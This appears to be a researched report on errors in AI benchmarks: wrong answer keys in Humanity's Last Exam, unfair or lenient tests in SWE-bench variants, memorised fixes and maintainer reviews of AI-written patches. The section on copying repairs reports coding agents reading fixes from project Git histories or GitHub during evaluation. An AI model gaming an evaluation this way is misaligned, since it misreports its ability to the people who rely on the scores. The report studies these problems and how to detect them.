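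Only 668 questions, or 27%, passed without changes. The team revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. The share of questions with faulty answer keys is below 73%, because many of the revised questions had errors only in the author's reasoning, which does not affect scores. The team also repaired only questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and marked questions in other fields as uncertain if it could not settle them.

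A better estimate, based on the test results, is that roughly a quarter of the text-only questions needed a change that could affect the score, though some of these changes only repaired notation. Zhai and colleagues ran eight models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions, and they give detailed scores for seven. GPT-5.2 gained 10.0 points on the full text-only set and 38.0 points on the items with a revised question or answer. If the whole gain came from those items, they make up about 26% of the set (10.0 / 38.0). The same calculation gives almost the same figure for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

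The results also support the explanation based on selection. If a question passed the filter because its key was wrong, it should often be fairly easy once the key is corrected. After the revisions, GPT-5.2 scored 52% on the corrected items and 43% on the full set. All seven models did better on the corrected items, though Gemini 3 Pro did so by less than a point. Uncertain questions with wrong keys may have lowered the scores on the full set, which would exaggerate the difference.

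These gains may be circular, because the team used models to look for suspicious questions and suggest repairs. That made it more likely to find errors where models disagreed with the key, and an expert might have accepted a model's answer too readily. One revised question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asks how often the second model will accept the draft if both are the same model. The original answer was less than always, because a graphics chip performs the two calculations slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who had watched such a system run could defend the original answer.

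The corrections raised the scores of all seven models by about 8 to 11 points but did not reverse the order of any two. They had a larger effect on HLE's other main result, which concerns how confident models say they are in their answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* reported that most models were badly overconfident. On the corrected items, GPT-5.2's *calibration error*, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 points. When an answer key is wrong, a model that is confident and right is recorded as confident and wrong, so faulty keys make models look more overconfident than they are.

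### HLE-Diamond and the rise from 8% to 68%

HLE's makers anticipated that errors in the answer keys would eventually limit scores. In *Nature* they announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version for researchers to move to once the best models reached that limit. They have since produced HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions split equally between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as a cleaned and refined version of the original questions, made with help from research communities.

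Artificial Analysis replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond in its index of model capabilities on 27 October 2026. The firm calls the new set a refined version but gives no further reason for the change (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Concern about faulty questions is a likely reason, since the firm revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in its own knowledge test at the same time.

| Model | Results published | Questions | Score |
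|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | early 2025 | HLE | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | HLE | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | HLE, text only | 40.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | HLE-Verified, text only | 48.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | 68% |

The rise from 8% to 68% reflects a real and very large improvement, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The questions differ, and HLE-Diamond should contain fewer wrong answer keys. o1's score of 8% was also artificially low, because the organisers had chosen the questions partly on the basis that o1 failed them. It scored above zero mainly because a model can fail a question once and get it right on another run. DeepSeek R1, which was not used for filtering, scored only 8.5% on the text-only questions, so the set was hard for other models of the time as well.

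As with MMLU, wrong answer keys limit even a perfect model's score. The limit is stricter here because most HLE questions require an exact answer, so a model will rarely match a wrong key by luck. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 85%, and if closer to a quarter were wrong, it would score about 75%. A score well above the limit would suggest that the model had learned some of the wrong keys.

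When some answer keys are wrong, two models can get the same score for different reasons. Suppose a fifth of the keys are wrong. A model that answers every sound question correctly and never matches a wrong key scores 80%. A model that answers only 90% of the sound questions correctly but matches 40% of the wrong keys also scores 80%. The second model knows less and has probably seen the answers, or learned from the same misleading sources as the question writers. Contamination is a serious possibility because the questions and answers have been public since January 2025, so the benchmark's makers list models released after Humanity's Last Exam separately in their results.

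It is unclear how far HLE-Diamond solves this. Artificial Analysis does not estimate how many faulty keys remain, and HLE-Diamond is public too. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on its reasoning questions, but only 58% and 50% on its knowledge questions. The models had no search tools, so they may simply not have known obscure facts. But obscure facts are also hard for reviewers to check, and any wrong keys that survived the cleaning may be concentrated in the knowledge questions.

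### The private sets

The organisers kept some questions private to check whether developers had fitted their models to the public ones. After the release, they accepted thousands of late submissions, which produced a second private set for future evaluations. The *Nature* paper reports no scores on either set, although it includes results for models released after the public questions were.

Scores on the private questions would help to interpret the high results of 2026. A model that had learned the public answers would do worse on private questions of equal difficulty, partly because it would no longer gain points by repeating mistakes in the public answer key. But the private questions went through much the same process as the public ones, so some of their official answers are probably wrong too, and FutureHouse and Alibaba could not check the private answers.

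The corrections in HLE-Verified offer another way to test whether a model has learned the answer key, without secret questions. A researcher could take the items whose original answer was clearly wrong and count how often the model gives that wrong answer. If it does so much more often than older models did, and the error does not appear elsewhere on the web, the model has most likely learned the key.

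## SWE-bench: tests that reject correct code and fixes learned in training

SWE-bench, one of the most widely used programming benchmarks, takes its tasks and the tests that grade solutions from the history of real software projects. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) drew on 12 popular Python projects. The best model they tested, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

### How a bug report becomes a benchmark task

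The projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users can open an *issue* to report a bug or ask for a feature. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes to the code that often includes new tests to show that the changes work. The maintainers, who run the project, discuss the proposal and may merge it into the code.

Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

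A model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, without seeing the tests or the original programmer's solution, known as the *reference patch*. The grader applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group checks whether the patch resolves the issue, using tests that failed before the original repair and passed after it. The second group, regression tests that passed both before and after, checks that the patch has not broken anything else. The patch has to pass every test in both groups.

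This method produces realistic tasks with little human labour, but the tests are poorly suited to judging other correct fixes. The programmer wrote them to confirm one particular fix, often after a discussion that settled details the issue had left open. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that one function ignored its "copy" setting. While discussing the pull request, the developers agreed to retire the setting and worked out the wording of a warning about it. A model that reads only the issue might sensibly make the setting work, but it would fail because the test requires that exact warning.

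The tests can also be too weak. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three coding systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong.

### SWE-bench Verified: 1,699 tasks reviewed, 500 kept

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its safety framework to track how well models work without supervision, but it was concerned that impossible tasks made the models look less capable than they were. In 2024, it had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 on either question or reported another major fault.

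The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the filter removed 68.3% in all. OpenAI then built a 500-task set called SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the longest tasks as it could and choosing the rest at random. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new set contains more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the filter had removed impossible ones.

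Some faulty tasks remained in SWE-bench Verified. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. If tasks that only one or two submissions had solved were faulty just as often, the total would be about 10%. Brand and Denain concluded that the error rate was between 5% and 10%.

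### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

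OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks they examined. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and demanded a particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions the task description had never mentioned. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

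The task pylint-4551 has a test that is too narrow. Pylint is a tool that checks Python code and includes a program that draws diagrams of software. The task is to make these diagrams show type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The original programmer wrote a helper function for this named `get_annotation`, and the test file begins by importing a function of that name. If a model gives its function another name, or solves the problem without a separate function, the import fails and none of the tests in the file can run, so the model fails even if its diagrams are correct.

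In sympy-18199, the test is too wide. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers *x* for which

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

that is, for which *x*<sup>*n*</sup> and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The issue reports that the function misses a solution when *a* is a multiple of *p*. With *n* = 5, *a* = 289 and *p* = 17, for instance, *x* = 0 is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17, but the function does not return it. The original pull request repaired this fault and resolved two other issues at the same time. It also extended the function to moduli that are not prime. The benchmark gives the model only the issue about the missing zero but runs the tests for all three. OpenAI found that models often repaired the fault described and then failed the tests for the other two.

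The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which were difficult for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The full set may contain more faulty tasks, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. If all 82 were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

OpenAI's estimate is higher than Epoch AI's mainly because its reviewers found faults in a larger share of tasks, not because it examined more tasks. Brand and Denain judged 35% of their sample invalid. At that rate, OpenAI's 138 tasks would contain 48 faulty ones, or 9.7% of the benchmark, which is close to the top of Epoch AI's range. OpenAI may have found more faults because six engineers reviewed each task, compared with two researchers at Epoch AI.

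Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to look for overly demanding tests in all 500 tasks. The models read each task's description and tests, then judged whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks (23%). On tasks already classified in earlier reviews, the pair flagged 89% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones. These were clear cases, and the pair may be less accurate on borderline ones.

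Aggarwal and Hu then had one of the model judges loosen the tests it had flagged, and reran them on 2,186 patches that had failed. This time 61% passed, though some of these patches are probably wrong, since a looser test also lets more bad code through. When they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Counting all the new passes on flagged tasks would credit each of the 30 best submissions with another 33 to 60 tasks, which is an upper limit on how many they had lost because the tests were too strict.

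As with Humanity's Last Exam, faults are most common in the items that strong models fail. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions had solved, but only 5% of those solved by at least 90% of submissions. This also helps explain how three reviewers missed the faults in 2024. A test that requires a certain function name can look reasonable to someone who has just read the solution containing it, but the problem becomes obvious when a capable model writes a different solution that works.

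### Fixes that models remember

The 12 projects, their issues and their fixes are all public. Half of the issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. Any model trained on public code has probably seen much of this material.

OpenAI first noticed the effect in its own model GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added it in about version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1). The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months.

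OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether other companies' models had also learned the fixes in training. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference patch and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get details from another model, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. When the rating was high, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

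OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and found strong evidence of recall in all three. After a hint about avoiding a database query when the username is missing, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact condition in the fix, which also covers a missing password. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted the lines that the fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and produced the substance of the task description and the fix.

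The three examples are not equally strong evidence that the models saw the benchmark in training. Claude could have learned the lines it quoted from any older copy of Astropy, because they were part of the library before the repair. Gemini's answer is harder to explain without exposure to the benchmark itself, because the task number has no meaning outside it. OpenAI's examples also do not show how common such recall is.

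In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each model a task's number and a few fragments of the issue, but no access to the code, and revealed more of the issue in each round. Human experts judged whether the replies contained correct details that the model had not yet received. Every model produced such details on more than 65% of the tasks. These include the name of the right file, which a model might guess from a good general knowledge of Django. On more than 18% of the tasks (over 90), the models recalled parts of the fix or the tests, which are much harder to guess.

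The team also disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and reordering and partly rewriting the code without changing what it did. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The same changes did not lower scores on tasks more recent than the models, so the changes themselves probably did not make the tasks harder. The drop on the older tasks suggests that the models had relied on familiar names and layouts. This kind of memory is broader than recalling a particular fix, and some of it would also help a programmer using these models to work on Django.

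### Why a vague task rewards memory

The two faults make each other worse. A capable model can solve a clear task with fair tests whether or not it has seen the fix. But when the tests require something the description leaves out, such as a particular name or message, skill may not be enough, while a model that has memorised the original fix can supply the missing detail.

Suppose that two models each solve 397 of the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no fault, or 95%. The first model remembers none of the fixes for the 82 faulty tasks and passes only 4 of them, by luck. The second remembers half of the fixes and passes 41. Their overall scores are 80.2% and 87.6%. The gap of more than seven points is too large to attribute to chance, even though the models are equally good at the tasks that measure skill fairly.

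Scores later passed the apparent limit of 83.6%. According to *SLR-Eval* (2026), the best score had reached 97% by September 2026. A model with that score fails 15 tasks, so it must pass at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks, which OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible.

Memory is probably not the only reason. Newer models may also be better at guessing unstated details from the way the rest of the project is written, as good programmers often can. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks that nearly all the top submissions had passed despite an unstated requirement, such as an exact error message. They suggest asking models to supply such details from the issue, first with the project's code and then without it. A model that succeeds only with the code is inferring the details, while one that succeeds without it is more likely to be remembering them.

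### SWE-Bench Pro: recommended in February, withdrawn in July

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes how the newer benchmark's design responds to both of the older one's problems.

To limit contamination, SWE-Bench Pro takes its 731 public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. These licences are meant to deter AI companies from training on the code. The benchmark also has a holdout set of 858 tasks and another 276 tasks based on code bought from startups. The copyleft code is still on the web, though, so a licence is a weaker barrier than secrecy.

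To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests would call. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to narrow tests, which reject valid solutions when a model has to choose its own names. But the requirements also leave the model less to design, which would raise its score even if the tests were fair.

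OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro because its interrogation method had found fewer and milder cases of recall there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The method did not measure the quality of the tests. One day after the recommendation, an outside auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with Claude's help, and urged developers not to switch.

The auditor's main complaint was that many of the tests were too lenient. In one task, users of the forum software NodeBB should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. Other tasks had requirements that went far beyond what the tests checked. In another task, the tests required incorrect code. The "is not one of" rule in the project Flipt originally behaved like "is one of". Flipt's developers later corrected this, but the benchmark had copied the earlier tests,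 so a model that wrote the rule correctly would fail.

OpenAI then did its own audit. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the result to 8 July 2026. An automatic filter examined the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents that could run the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each one.

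OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). The company estimated the share of broken tasks at about 30% and retracted its recommendation. The true figure could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds: tests that were too strict, descriptions that left out things the tests required, tests that covered so little that an incomplete solution could pass, and misleading descriptions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, in which the description called for one space but the hidden test expected two.

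### Passing tasks that are broken

The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this rise came from test conditions. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium effort in Deng and colleagues' paper, under a $2 spending limit. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with that limit and 41.8% without it. Most of the rise must have another cause, such as better models.

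The higher figure has a problem of its own. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%. A score of 80.3% therefore means that the model passed broken tasks, and that these passes make up at least 10.3% of the benchmark. In general, if *s* is the score and *b* is the share of broken tasks, the share of the benchmark that consists of passes on broken tasks is at least

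$$s - (1 - b)$$

The table repeats the calculation with each review's own count.

| | Agents' review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks broken mainly by low-coverage tests | 30 | 69 |
| Passes on broken tasks still to explain | 26 | 36 |

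Low-coverage tests, which let a model pass with a partial solution, are the simplest explanation, but there are too few of them to account for all the passes. Even if the model passed every task with such tests, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with another kind of fault. On those tasks, correct code may fail, but a model can still pass by producing the particular answer the tests expect. It might guess a missing detail from the surrounding code, or ignore a misleading instruction because the rest of the project does things differently. It might also remember the original fix, or find and copy it.

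So 80.3% could overstate or understate a model's skill. Models lose points for good work when tests are too strict or descriptions are misleading, and they gain unearned points from weak tests and remembered fixes. The score alone doesn't show which effect is larger, and the balance can differ between models.

### Copying the repair from the project's history

Programmers use Git to record every change to a project. SWE-Bench Pro gave the model a copy of the project with its full Git history, which included the fix the model was supposed to write. A model working as an agent can run Git commands, so it could find the fix there or download a newer version of the project from GitHub.

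Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, reviewed runs by several models. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had cheated in more than 12% of their runs by reading the answer, VentureBeat reported in May 2026. Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault, but others found the same weakness. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) saw agents look up fixes, so they hid the project's history and blocked GitHub, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes all history after the date of the issue and cuts off the network, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

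*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied solutions from GitHub word for word on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of those tasks but failed the other 114, which are worth 15.6 points on the 731-task benchmark. The number of copied solutions therefore overstates how much the model depended on copying.

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents in June 2026, according to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. The Decoder reported that it did so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The change raised the score of OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points, and Codex overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

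### The repaired version

Scale AI published a repaired version in October 2026 with Reflection AI, another AI company. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that AI audits had flagged. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up two-thirds of the original benchmark, but many were not broken in OpenAI's sense. For 247 of them, the main fault lay in the grading setup, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests and ran out of memory. Another 212, or 29% of the original benchmark, had faults in the description or the tests. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, although many of the repairs were small additions to the text.

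When a test required something reasonable that the description had left out, the engineers added it to the description. A second engineer, who had not seen the solution, then had to solve the task from the new text. When a test depended on how the original programmer had happened to write the code, they discarded the task, because stating the requirement would have revealed the solution. They did not loosen any tests. In one repaired task, a program lists the applications on a Mac. The hidden test required "Sample", but models following the old description reported "Sample.app", and none had solved the task. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ending, all five systems the team compared solved it.

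Adding the missing detail also reduces the advantage of a model that has memorized the fix, since every model now receives the same information. But it leaves the model fewer decisions to make. Loosening the tests, as Aggarwal and Hu did, would leave those decisions to the model but could let wrong solutions pass.

On the new version, Dan and colleagues blocked all network access except the connection to the model, and graded each patch on a fresh copy of the project. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, failing only four, and the weakest of the 11 systems solved 87.2%, so the benchmark was nearly saturated at release. The bug fixes are also older than the models, so the models may have learned them in training, and blocking network access does not remove that knowledge.

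Artificial Analysis has since replaced DeepSWE as well. Its index now includes 132 unpublished tasks from FrontierCode, a benchmark made by the company Cognition. Agents may use the internet, but they score zero if a check finds that they looked up the original repair. FrontierCode also grades each patch on whether a maintainer would merge it, not just on whether it passes tests.

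## Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

SWE-bench's tests check only how code behaves. A project's maintainers also read a patch before merging it and may reject it because it is hard to follow, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests don't cover. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model can write an acceptable fix for 60% of real issues. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a study that measured the difference.

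### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches from runs that Epoch AI had already done with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main analysis uses the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counts every patch that failed them as a rejection.

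The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally do, but in private copies of the projects. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to one they could merge. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so the researchers told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. The researchers also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models because missing tests would normally count against a patch.

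The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They reviewed the AI-written patches mixed with 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had merged years before. The blinding was probably imperfect, since a maintainer might remember an old repair or recognise a model's coding style.

### Adjusting for inconsistent reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. Most of the human patches were at least close to acceptable. On average, the maintainers judged them 90% of the way to a patch they could merge. Reviewers evidently differ over the last details, so even an AI patch as good as a merged human one would have had only about a 68% chance of acceptance. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the rate for human patches:

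$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{acceptance rate for the model}}{\text{acceptance rate for human patches}}$$

If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the tasks and the human patches for 68%, the model's adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The automatic score needs no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or about 56%. The unadjusted acceptance rate was 34.9 points lower, at about 21%. Dividing by 0.68 raises it to 31% and narrows the gap to about 25 points. METR's own figure for the gap, which excludes a few corrupted patches, is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

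That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline. With only 47 patches, a 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 18 and 30 points. If the maintainers recognised some human patches and judged them more leniently, the baseline is too high and the models look worse than they are. But neither problem is large enough to explain the whole gap, since even an unlikely baseline of 55% would leave 18 points.

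The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the results can't show whether pytest has higher standards or just had a stricter reviewer.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. The automatic score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was the opposite.

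The researchers also estimated the task length, measured by how long a person would take, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and 8 minutes when it meant writing code the maintainers would accept. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, so the researchers had to extrapolate.

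### Why the maintainers said no

The maintainers sorted their rejections into three main groups. Some patches did not resolve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's standards. In the first two groups, the tests had accepted faulty code. The third group is a problem of construct validity, because the tests were never meant to measure code quality.

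The reasons maintainers rejected patches changed from one model to the next. They accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches also passed the tests without properly solving the problem. They accepted only slightly more from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although many of its rejected patches now passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

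The study's main limitation is that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after reading the maintainers' comments. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The study also covers only part of one benchmark and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for models from late 2026.

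### How a test can err in both directions

OpenAI's audit found the opposite fault, tests that reject correct code, in more than half of the tasks it covered. METR looked for this fault too. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches from 27 tasks and found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task.

Both results can be true, mainly because the tasks were chosen differently. OpenAI had audited only tasks that o3 often failed, while the 27 tasks came from a pilot and a later check, apparently without that filter. Suppose, based on OpenAI's count, that 82 of the 500 tasks have unfair tests. A model that solves 32% of the benchmark, about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the three projects, fails 340 tasks, so unfair tests can explain at most 24% of its failures. A model that solves 80% fails only 100 tasks, so unfair tests could explain up to 82% of its failures.

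The two teams also judged different things. OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a test would reject some correct solution, while the maintainers judged a particular patch, which might have been wrong anyway. The sample was only 27 tasks, so finding one case is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

A set of tests can make both mistakes at once. If *q* is the share of a model's patches that deserve acceptance, *r* is the share of good patches that the tests reject, and *w* is the share of bad patches that they accept, the model's score is

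$$s = q(1-r) + (1-q)w$$

Suppose that *r* and *w* are both 20%, so the tests fail 20% of good patches and pass 20% of bad ones. A model whose patches are good half the time then scores 50%, which is correct, although a fifth of the individual verdicts are wrong. The score is too high for a weaker model with 20% good patches, which gets 32%, and too low for a stronger one with 90%, which gets 74%.

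Real error rates vary between tasks and models, but the two studies fit this pattern. The maintainers reviewed patches from fairly weak models, whose scores were raised a lot by lenient tests. If 31% of those patches were acceptable and 56% passed the tests, at least 36% of the unacceptable ones must have passed (25/69). OpenAI was concerned with models that scored around 80%. Lenient tests could add little to these models' scores because few of their patches were bad, while unfair tests could fail more of their good patches.

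### FrontierCode: turning a maintainer's judgement into a rubric

Cognition designed FrontierCode to reduce both kinds of error and to measure code quality. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

For every task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some as *blockers*, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets, including minor ones such as readability. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks test whether the patch changes files it should have left alone, and whether the model's own new tests correctly fail on the original, faulty code. A judge model assesses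 style. To avoid rejecting good code over a function name, another model can adapt the tests to the names the patch uses.

One task asks for all of a program's warnings to be printed through a function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the other lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if a programmer later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, only the first line of each warning would go to the new place. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

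A different maintainer might have merged that patch and tidied it up later. The human baseline of 68% shows how often reviewers disagree with a project's earlier decision, and *Introducing FrontierCode* gives no similar figure for its own criteria. Before a task is accepted, its author does check whether a deliberately bad solution can pass and whether a good but unusual one can fail. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in accuracy, which they describe in one place as fewer wrong acceptances than SWE-Bench Pro and in another as fewer wrong acceptances and wrong rejections than other leading benchmarks. Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results because it trains its own coding models, as its *Research* page explains.

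The table shows the best published score at each of three dates. The September figures come from the comparison of six models in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the October figure comes from Artificial Analysis.

| Date (2026) | Version | Tasks | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | First release, 50 hardest tasks | 50 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| June | First release, 100 hardest tasks | 100 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
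| June | First release, all tasks | 150 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| September | 1.1, 100 hardest tasks | 100 | Claude Fable 5 | 53.5% |
| September | 1.1, all tasks | 150 | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9% |
| October | 2.0 | 132 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 46% |

The versions are not directly comparable, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the group lists version 2.0 separately. Three models tied for second place on version 2.0 at 42%. With 132 tasks, a four-point lead could easily be due to chance.

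Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro but scored 53.4% on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.1. Quality standards explain only part of that difference, because these tasks were also chosen for difficulty and have much shorter descriptions.

GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the same tasks after receiving instructions to follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says it had not tuned these instructions to the benchmark. METR's researchers thought this kind of help might improve quality, but a single score can't show how much difference the instructions made.

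### GDPval: professionals as graders

OpenAI had already built a benchmark that applies a professional standard to work outside programming. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. People with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. A typical task has a request, some reference files and a finished product, such as a report or spreadsheet, made by a human expert.

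To grade a model, another expert in the same occupation compares unlabeled work from the model and the human expert, then picks the better one or declares a tie. The main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. As in the maintainers' review, graders could sometimes guess the source, for instance because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

A comparison scores 1 if the grader prefers the model, 0 if the grader prefers the human and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders with scores *H*<sub>1</sub> and *H*<sub>2</sub> is the average of

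$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

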